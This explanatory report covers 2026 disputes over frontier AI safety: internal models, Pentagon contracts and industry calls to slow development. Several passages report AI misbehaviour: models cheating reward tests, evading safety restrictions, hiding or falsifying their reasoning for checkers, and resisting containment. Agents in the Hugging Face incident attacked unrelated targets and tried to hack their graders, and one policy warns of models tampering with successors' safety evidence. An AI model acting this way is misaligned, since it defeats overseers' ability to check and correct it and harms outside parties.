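Some of the most striking results of 2026 came from models the public could not use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, recounted that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An OpenAI model, which the company has not named, also played a key part in the attack on Hugging Face, even though OpenAI had not released it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had since deactivated the model.

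Internal use carries its own risks, because staff may give a model access to confidential systems and let it work for long periods with little supervision. Anthropic's policy warns that a model used widely inside an AI company might manipulate how its successors are trained, or tamper with the evidence about their safety. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but it can use the model in the meantime.

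OpenAI has gradually extended its rules to earlier stages of development. Astra had to pass an alignment check before staff could use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November, with separate protections for research, internal use and public release. These rules matter most to insiders, because outsiders may not know that an internal model exists.

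### The debate of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that researchers had found no technical solution for the most advanced ones.

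They described two main problems. The first was that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. The second was that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading version of it for the people checking them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, or no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

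Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A middle proposal was to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Outsiders might still benefit through products for business, science or mathematics, without access to the full model. This would make misuse by the public harder, but it would do little about the risk of a model deceiving the company's own staff.

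An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company said it might hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests, and that it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In these replies, neither company committed to withholding a particular model.

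Two dozen anonymous sources are a lot for a news report, but the two companies have thousands of employees, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. People alarmed by the models were probably more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Still, OpenAI's published tests of Astra had already found some of the evasion the sources described.

Six days after the report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He also announced a delay to training and a 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research. Staff concerns may have contributed, but the article is unlikely to have caused all three measures, because Anthropic had mentioned the training delay in its reply to Mills. Anthropic has not said who first proposed the release pause.

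Amodei has written that Anthropic often gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought this was sometimes true, but that at other times Anthropic did not make the sacrifice or was forced to act as it did, in ways outsiders could not see. The release pause could be a real sacrifice, because Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and its investors expect growth. But the company can keep selling its existing models, and better filters would protect it from scandals and lawsuits. The cost will depend on how long the pause lasts, which Anthropic decides.

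None of the stated reasons for these five delays was a government order. Regulators have caused other delays. In June 2024 Meta postponed the launch of its AI assistant in Europe after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to pause plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts. The regulator's concern was privacy, not catastrophic risk, and the delay didn't require a protest by Meta's staff. The assistant reached the European Union in March 2025, a longer delay than those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's open-weight model and Astra combined.

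## Military contracts at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Google's 2018 promise to stay out of weapons and some kinds of surveillance was another voluntary policy, and the company withdrew it on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. Google cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. The old principles had ruled out certain uses in advance. Google now judges uses case by case, and Turner understands the test to be whether "the benefits substantially outweigh the harms". Staff who thought a military project was wrong could no longer argue that it broke Google's own rules.

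In 2018 Google leaders including Hassabis and Jeff Dean, along with several colleagues, had also personally signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google's revision of its principles did not release them from that pledge.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents, which the outlet sued to obtain. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", brief officials on where AI was heading, and join them in simulated crises. Anthropic was therefore a willing military supplier, and its later dispute with the Pentagon was about two limits on how the military could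 use its models.

### Anthropic's refusal

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to drop these limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to a summary of the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

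Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses and that people had to place some trust in the military "to do the right thing", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). But Nolan cites legal experts who say that agencies may buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. A source told Axios that the Pentagon's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow the analysis of Americans' locations, web browsing and financial records bought from brokers. Michael was still on the phone making that offer when Hegseth announced the punishment, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026).

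On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The government usually reserves that penalty for companies from hostile countries, such as the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors would have to stop using Claude altogether, but later limited the ban to their Pentagon work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged that Anthropic could lose billions of dollars in revenue.

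Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and ruled in August that it was unlawful. The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had enough grounds to treat Claude as a national-security risk.

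On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on them.

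The company's leaders made the refusal themselves, so they had no one to persuade, and there is no public evidence that staff had to pressure them. They gave up a large customer and accepted a long legal fight to keep two contract terms, which makes this one of the costliest decisions any AI developer has made on principle.

It had less effect on the military. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on the day of Hegseth's deadline. The Pentagon kept using Claude for months while it arranged replacements. According to a Wall Street Journal report that The Intercept cites, American commanders used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Amodei said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike on a girls' school in Minab, but that this use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. The Pentagon said in September that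 it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

### Support from rivals' staff

Employees of competing companies took Anthropic's side. Almost 500 people at OpenAI and Google signed a letter during the dispute, according to Townhall. On 26 February Alex Turner, then at Google DeepMind, urged colleagues in an internal discussion channel to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 of them reacted with a heart, and Turner privately invited them to sign a petition asking Dean to resist a similar deal at Google. About 250 people signed within a day or two.

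When Anthropic sued, the nonprofit Protect Democracy organised an amicus brief (a document in which outsiders advise a court) on behalf of AI professionals at other companies. Turner recruited eight of the 18 signers from Google DeepMind and approached Dean, who also signed. Dean was Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project, and he was publicly opposing the Pentagon while Google negotiated with it. Turner also sent Google's lawyers several memos asking them to file a brief for the company. Google never did, though Microsoft filed one.

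The brief seems to have worried the Pentagon. On 18 March the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some officials were reluctant to depend on Google because it had left Maven in 2018. A former official said the signatures had added to their concern that Google might back out again. The 2018 protest was still affecting Google's military business eight years later, and Turner can reasonably claim to have added to the Pentagon's hesitation. But the hesitation lasted only weeks, and it could even have worked against him. A supplier whose commitment is in doubt has a reason to offer easier terms, though no public evidence shows that Google eased its terms for that reason.

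Turner also looked for help outside the companies. At a Paris conference on AI ethics in February, he asked Stuart Russell, a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, to support Anthropic. Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" on stage, and his organisation promised to poll its members on a statement. Turner says the organisation never held the poll and stopped answering his messages.

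### OpenAI's deal and what changed in it

On the morning of 27 February, Altman said he shared Anthropic's red lines. By the end of the day, OpenAI had its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI had already accepted an "all lawful uses" clause covering a chatbot service for Pentagon staff. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that Google and xAI had accepted the clause first.

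Nolan reported that OpenAI's staff protested, some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). On 2 March the company announced new terms, which it published alongside the original ones in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

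| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Terms after 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their "private information" | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from brokers |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | No specific exclusion | They need a new agreement |
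| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The clause on purchased data was a substantial gain. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that the original wording, "private information", would not have stopped the Pentagon from using data bought from brokers, the kind of data it had reportedly wanted Anthropic to let it analyse. The new clause still covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so lawyers could argue over whether it applies to data about Americans that the military collects while looking for something else.

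OpenAI's staff won no concessions on weapons. The contract requires human control only where the law or the Pentagon's own policy already requires it. OpenAI argues that it has protection beyond the contract's wording because it keeps its own safety filters, involves employees with security clearances, and runs the model in the cloud, so the model can't be installed on a drone. It also says that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so the Pentagon could not weaken the limits by changing its rules.

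Outsiders can check little of this. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew that statement. The government blacked out the whole oversight section in the version dated 27 February.

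OpenAI's staff can claim some credit for the March changes, but customers and the press were criticising the deal at the same time, and Altman's admission was mostly about how the deal looked. The Pentagon also had reasons to be flexible. It had just expelled Anthropic, the first company it had approved for classified work. It had also always maintained that it didn't intend to spy on Americans, so putting that in writing was a small concession.

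### Turner's two months inside Google

Turner first looked for a way to end Google's sales to immigration agencies, after federal officers killed two people in Minneapolis in January 2026. When the Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic, he shifted to trying to stop a similar military deal at Google. He doubted that petitions, sit-ins or even mass resignations would work. He thought Google would care about losing a few people it could hardly replace, but not about losing 100 ordinary engineers.

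Turner settled on Dean. In a shorter version of his account, published by Transformer, he writes that he wanted Dean to threaten to leave if Google signed. Several senior employees indicated that they would support Dean if he confronted Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. But Turner did not want the plan to depend on them, because Google could break up a larger group by offering some of its members retention bonuses.

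He also expected Pichai to respond to a threat with vague promises, so he used his holiday to write 25 pages of specific demands for Dean to make. They included contract terms that prohibited untargeted profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, chosen by the chief scientist, would advise on government contracts. Google's cloud division would have two seats, and the body could delay a deal by up to ten days. Management could overrule the body, but would have to disclose doing so in a yearly report to all AI staff. Experts in military and surveillance law reviewed the text, and one called it "actually pretty good".

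When Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March, Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them passed him on to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said he would not hear back for months. He offered to fly to London to answer questions but got no reply. Throughout March, senior managers had assured him that Google would never accept an "all lawful use" deal. He had sent some of them a memo explaining why he thought it would.

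Turner infers from the lack of binding limits in the final contract that Dean never threatened to leave. This does not quite follow, since Dean could have made the threat and still failed to win any limits. Turner has kept their conversation private, and Dean's reasons are not publicly known. The plan might have worked if Dean had carried it out, so its failure does not show that a threat from someone that important would be useless.

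### What Google signed

On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They argued that this was the only way to be sure that Google would not contribute to harm. Google signed the Pentagon deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter had been public for only a few hours, so it had almost no chance of affecting a contract that was ready to sign.

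The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". It adds that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers read "should not" as advice the Pentagon is free to ignore, and the agreement does not define "appropriate".

Charlie Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that Google's contract lacked even the guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance that OpenAI's seemed to contain. He said Google must remove any safety filter that stops the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that the unpublished parts might undermine its assurances.

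Google would also struggle to enforce a stricter contract. The Pentagon's classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so Google cannot see what officers ask Gemini or what they do with the answers. Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon was getting only API access, meaning its software sends requests to the model. Turner considers this misleading because he thinks Google probably installs the model on servers inside the military's own network, where nobody at Google could review the requests.

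### The defence and the departures

In an internal memo, Google's management told staff that the company "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. The memo did not mention the new agreement. Hassabis gave DeepMind's staff a fuller defence, saying that Google's principles had not changed and that the company had to work with governments so that democratic values would win out. On his last day, Turner replied in the discussion channel that Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the bans on weapons and surveillance.

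Hassabis's argument about democracies is stronger than his claim about the principles. Someone can sincerely believe that the American military needs the best AI and that a company should not overrule an elected government. But those beliefs justify selling to the Pentagon more than they justify the terms of the sale. Turner's framework would have allowed many military uses, and OpenAI had obtained firmer wording on surveillance two months earlier.

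Hassabis also thought that a person with influence inside the company was a better safeguard than a governance board, which he expected to fail "when it came to the crunch". He had once tried to give DeepMind a partly independent board, and Pichai had refused. Turner points out that Hassabis was in a position to influence the Pentagon contract, and that the contract contains no binding limits. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but there is no public evidence that he did.

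Few people resigned over the deal. Turner left and published his account in July. He then knew of only one other person who had quit over it, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, who said that management had "lost its moral compass". Sofia Liguori stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, but did not resign until October. Biddle reports that she had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, and that Google's contract with the Israeli government had already made her question her job. Others objected but stayed, including the DeepMind scientist Andreas Kirsch, who said he was "incredibly ashamed", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

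Dean left Google in August, although Pichai tried to keep him. Turner praised him for honouring his 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected his departure to the Pentagon. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman on the same day that Dean left, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes other serious problems at the laboratory. Even if the contract contributed to Dean's decision, he left more than three months after Google signed it, too late for a threat to leave to prevent it.

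The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 DeepMind staff in Britain were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its weapons pledge. The drive did not prevent the Pentagon deal a year later. British law can force an employer to recognise a union with enough support, but only for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. Recognition could make it safer for staff to organise, but it would not give them a right to negotiate over who Google's customers are.

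### The drone contest Google left

Google withdrew from one military project in 2026, after advancing in a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build software that would let commanders direct swarms of drones by voice. It told the government of its decision on 11 February, citing a lack of "resourcing". The Next Web reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records reviewed by Bloomberg.

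Google's withdrawal from the contest may be the clearest recent case of its safeguards changing a military decision, and it happened without a petition or a resignation. Google first set up this kind of ethics review after the 2018 Maven protest, so the protesters may deserve some of the credit. It is not publicly known who raised the objection, or whether a shortage of engineers also mattered. Google also risked fairly little by withdrawing, because the contest was optional and Hegseth had not yet threatened Anthropic with blacklisting.

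Reviewers could see what the drone software was for. Under the classified contract, the Pentagon gets a general-purpose model and decides later how to use it, so there may never be a specific weapons project for reviewers to reject. An officer could use Gemini to help plan a drone attack without anyone at Google learning of it. An ethics review that works for individual products therefore gives insiders little control over how a model is used under a general licence.

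### Why the outcome differed from 2018

The best-supported explanation for why Google did not back down, as it had over Maven, is that the government could punish it for refusing. When Google left Maven, it lost a small contract and some goodwill in Washington. By the time it signed in April 2026, its executives had seen the government penalize Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit had declined that month to suspend the penalty while the case continued. Google also had large government contracts to protect and was fighting the Justice Department over its alleged monopolies.

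No Google executive has said that the company acted out of fear, and its earlier conduct suggests that it wanted the work anyway. It dropped its weapons pledge a year before Hegseth's ultimatum, and it accepted "all lawful use" for unclassified work before the government punished Anthropic. The threat probably made it harder for Google to back out of military work that its leaders had already chosen to pursue. Its leaders were less committed to such work in 2018, and Maven was easy to give up.

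Rivals' earlier decisions to sign explain less. They let Google argue that refusing would achieve nothing, and by early May Nolan could add Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia to the list of companies that had accepted similar terms. But Google was one of the first to accept the clause for unclassified work, so it helped set the standard that it could later say everyone followed. Turner thinks Google might have been able to form a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier. That was most plausible in late February, when Altman was still publicly defending Anthropic's red lines.

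Layoffs probably weakened ordinary staff's bargaining position. About a third of the April letter's signatories stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Even the later total of about a thousand signatories was well under 1% of the workforce, compared with about 5% for the Maven letter. Current and former employees blame job cuts and automation for the low turnout, but it could also mean that fewer people objected or fewer knew. Layoffs cannot explain why the most valuable researchers achieved so little, because companies were still competing fiercely to hire them. Pichai's attempt to keep Dean suggests that Dean had considerable leverage.

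The loss of internal forums had a limited effect within DeepMind, where Turner could still reach hundreds of colleagues through a discussion channel and collect 250 signatures in about two days. He recruited people privately because he understood that Google disapproved of open organising there. The closures may have done more to stop a protest from spreading to the rest of Google, where the Maven campaign had found most of its support.

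Google had been secretive before, hiding its part in Maven for five months, and by late February 2026 newspapers were reporting that a classified deal was close. The timing was different. The Maven protesters were fighting a contract with an expiry date, so Google could give way by not renewing it. In 2026 most staff learned of the deal after Google had signed it, if they learned of it at all, and Turner heard through a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

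Secrecy helps explain why Google made no concessions after signing. OpenAI faced the same government and the same job market, but it signed on the day Anthropic was punished, when the industry was watching. It improved its terms within three days. Google signed two months later and never announced the deal to its staff. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that management seemed to hope people had "moved on".

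## The call to slow AI development, July to December 2026

Google's leaders overrode the employees who opposed the company's 2026 Pentagon deal. Three months later, staff at several frontier AI developers signed a statement about the pace of AI research, and this time many of the developers' leaders signed it too.

By the end of July, 1,171 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They added that governments and companies might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged each of them from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development.

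Such tools might include a way for outsiders to check how much computing power a company uses for training, or rules about who has to slow down and when. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although headlines such as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) gave that impression.

Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic founders signed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief AI scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Other signatories included Jan Leike and John Schulman, who had both left OpenAI in 2024.

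The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman had said in an interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement that such tools are needed, including the ability to slow AI down. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

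### What it means when the chief executive signs

Unlike most petitions to managers, this one supported a view Amodei already held, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of leverage over employers.

Signing was also fairly safe. In 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter did so anonymously. In 2026, an OpenAI employee could sign alongside the company's chief scientist. The low risk helps explain why so many people signed, but it also makes it harder to tell how strongly each of them felt. Some clearly felt strongly, such as Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote beside his signature that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

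The executives' signatures were still useful. Schulman, by then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. Developers that would each slow down if the others did may all keep racing because each doubts that the others would slow down. A public list of senior people at competing companies can reduce that doubt better than a private conversation between two of them.

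Gao's comment also explains why the signers turned to the government. A company that slowed down alone might lose its place to a competitor, as Anthropic had argued when it dropped its promise to pause. Companies may not be free to agree to slow down together either. Amodei later wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, so a pact to train less capable models could be illegal even if everyone involved had good motives.

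Another, less flattering explanation is that the request required no sacrifice from the signers' employers. Executives could sign it whether they wanted strict regulation or only wanted to look responsible. Schulman hoped companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, but the signers did not demand this. If they had asked their employers to postpone a particular training run, the executives would have had to choose between signing and carrying on as planned.

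The US government later took some steps in the direction the signers wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also cited a White House accord on superintelligence that encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators. It is unclear how much the statement contributed to either.

### Amodei's September plan

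In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) turned the July request into a plan. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

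Amodei had seen little point in a pause when others proposed one in 2023, because he did not know what anyone would do with the time. Models then could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to study those dangers. He compared slowing down to study them with trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 models misbehaved in ways researchers could learn from, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

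His plan had three parts:

- Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

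Anthropic committed itself at once to the evaluators. The other two parts depended on competitors or governments.

Amodei took his title from the July statement and linked to it, so the signers influenced at least his wording. But he had signed it himself, and may have reached the same view without the other 1,170 signers.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, now had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The arrangement is modeled on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff.

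METR had also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. In early November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the increase. An ordinary employee who published such an estimate without permission would risk dismissal. But the finding supported Amodei's argument, so its publication does not show what would happen if METR wanted to publish something Anthropic disliked.

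OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, under rules that cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay a report.

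These arrangements could help safety-minded employees. The right-to-warn signers wanted an independent organisation to hear their concerns, and an evaluator in the building is easier to approach than a regulator. Evaluators also don't depend on the company's managers for promotion. They could check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust, such as how much computing power goes to safety research or whether a delay happened.

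Their weakness is that a critical report can stop a training run only if someone with authority acts on it. The access is also voluntary. Amodei wants the law to require it of every frontier developer, which would make it harder for a company to end the arrangement after a report it disliked.

### OpenAI's rules and its proposal for shared limits

OpenAI changed its own practices before it proposed limits for the whole industry. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. By 18 November it was monitoring most uses of its models, including all internal use where a model could operate tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

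OpenAI also hoped that the safety documentation it had called for in September would eventually amount to a full "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used by aviation and nuclear power companies. It described this as a goal, since each new level of AI capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. An employee who thought a training run was unsafe could point to missing documentation, but could not yet hold the company to the standard of a full safety case.

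On 22 November Pachocki went further, proposing that developers agree on ceilings for their models and promise not to exceed them until researchers had reached particular milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. The ceilings would depend partly on perplexity, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) described as a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

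Perplexity is simple to calculate. Take a passage of N pieces of text, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces that actually came next. Then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave each correct piece a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A model that gave each one a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a ceiling on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

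Developers could measure perplexity during pretraining, before a model was finished. But they would have to test on the same text, keep that text out of their training data and allow for the different ways their models divide it into tokens. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone would miss that improvement, which is a good reason for Pachocki's plan to use other measures too.

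Pachocki did not propose a first ceiling or a starting date, according to 凤凰网's *监管风暴前夜，OpenAI首席科学家抛出重磅提议* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report. He warned that AI might start speeding up its own development as early as 2027. Altman publicly called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time.

A week later Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal in a company post. They wanted to limit how far AI systems could exceed human abilities and have developers show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also published how its own perplexity scores had changed over time, to help establish a common measure. Altman and Brockman did not specify where the thresholds would be or how a company would pass the check. Altman also took employees through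 three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

Pachocki had done roughly what Schulman had asked for in July, and he had his chief executive's support. But the ceilings would restrain OpenAI only once other companies accepted them. Democrats had also just won the midterm elections, and Congress was likely to scrutinize AI companies more closely. A company that expects regulation has an interest in proposing the terms, whatever its leaders believe about the danger.

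### The measures of 30 November

Amodei's second essay included a step that Anthropic could take without waiting for anyone. The company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, gives the fullest account of this and the measures that went with it:

- Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of others indefinitely.
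- For 14 days after training each new frontier model, the company would not use it for research into making later models more capable.
- Anthropic had limited the internal use of one frontier model until it could do more tests, besides pausing the general release of new ones.

Anthropic planned to use the extra weeks to find and fix security flaws, and to build tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also planned to replace some outside software with its own, and to clean up the text used in pretraining and the tasks used in reinforcement learning, since flaws in either can cause a model to behave badly. These details come from a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

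Amodei promised to extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic itself will judge whether they have. Meanwhile, the company was continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

He wanted Congress to go much further than his company had. He proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and wanted the government to be able to block the training or release of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic's 14-day delay was less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommended. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the delay as an experiment and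 a small first step towards such a limit.

### Why Anthropic delayed training

Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred, and that Anthropic had acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". But in September he had named the attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons for slowing AI down, and acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Those incidents influenced the policy that the delay put into practice, even if none of them prompted the delay.

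The evidence that staff pressure caused the delay is circumstantial. Anthropic employees had signed the July statement, and some of the people who spoke to Mills in November wanted the companies to stop training new models. Her article came too late to prompt the decision, but the internal arguments she described could have prompted it. However, the July signers had not asked Anthropic to postpone anything, and Amodei attributed the decision only to "we" in his announcement.

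When Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, by contrast, Amodei himself described his safety team's warning and his response. Similar testimony about the training delay could show that pressure from employees caused it. Without such testimony, it is about as likely that Amodei and his staff had come to agree and nobody needed to press him.

Amodei is himself a safety-minded insider, with formal authority that most others lack, so in that sense an insider did cause the delay. It is less clear whether a different chief executive would have done the same. OpenAI had paused some of its training months earlier, after its models attacked another business, so a developer may slow down for reasons that have little to do with its leader's convictions.

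Anthropic may have had other reasons for the pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader asked whether it was "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. This is possible because the company had released two new models on 9 November. Another reader replied that if the pause were only a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. The evaluators from METR could also check. Moving more than 100 people to different work is the more convincing sign of a real change in priorities, because a sham pause would not require it.

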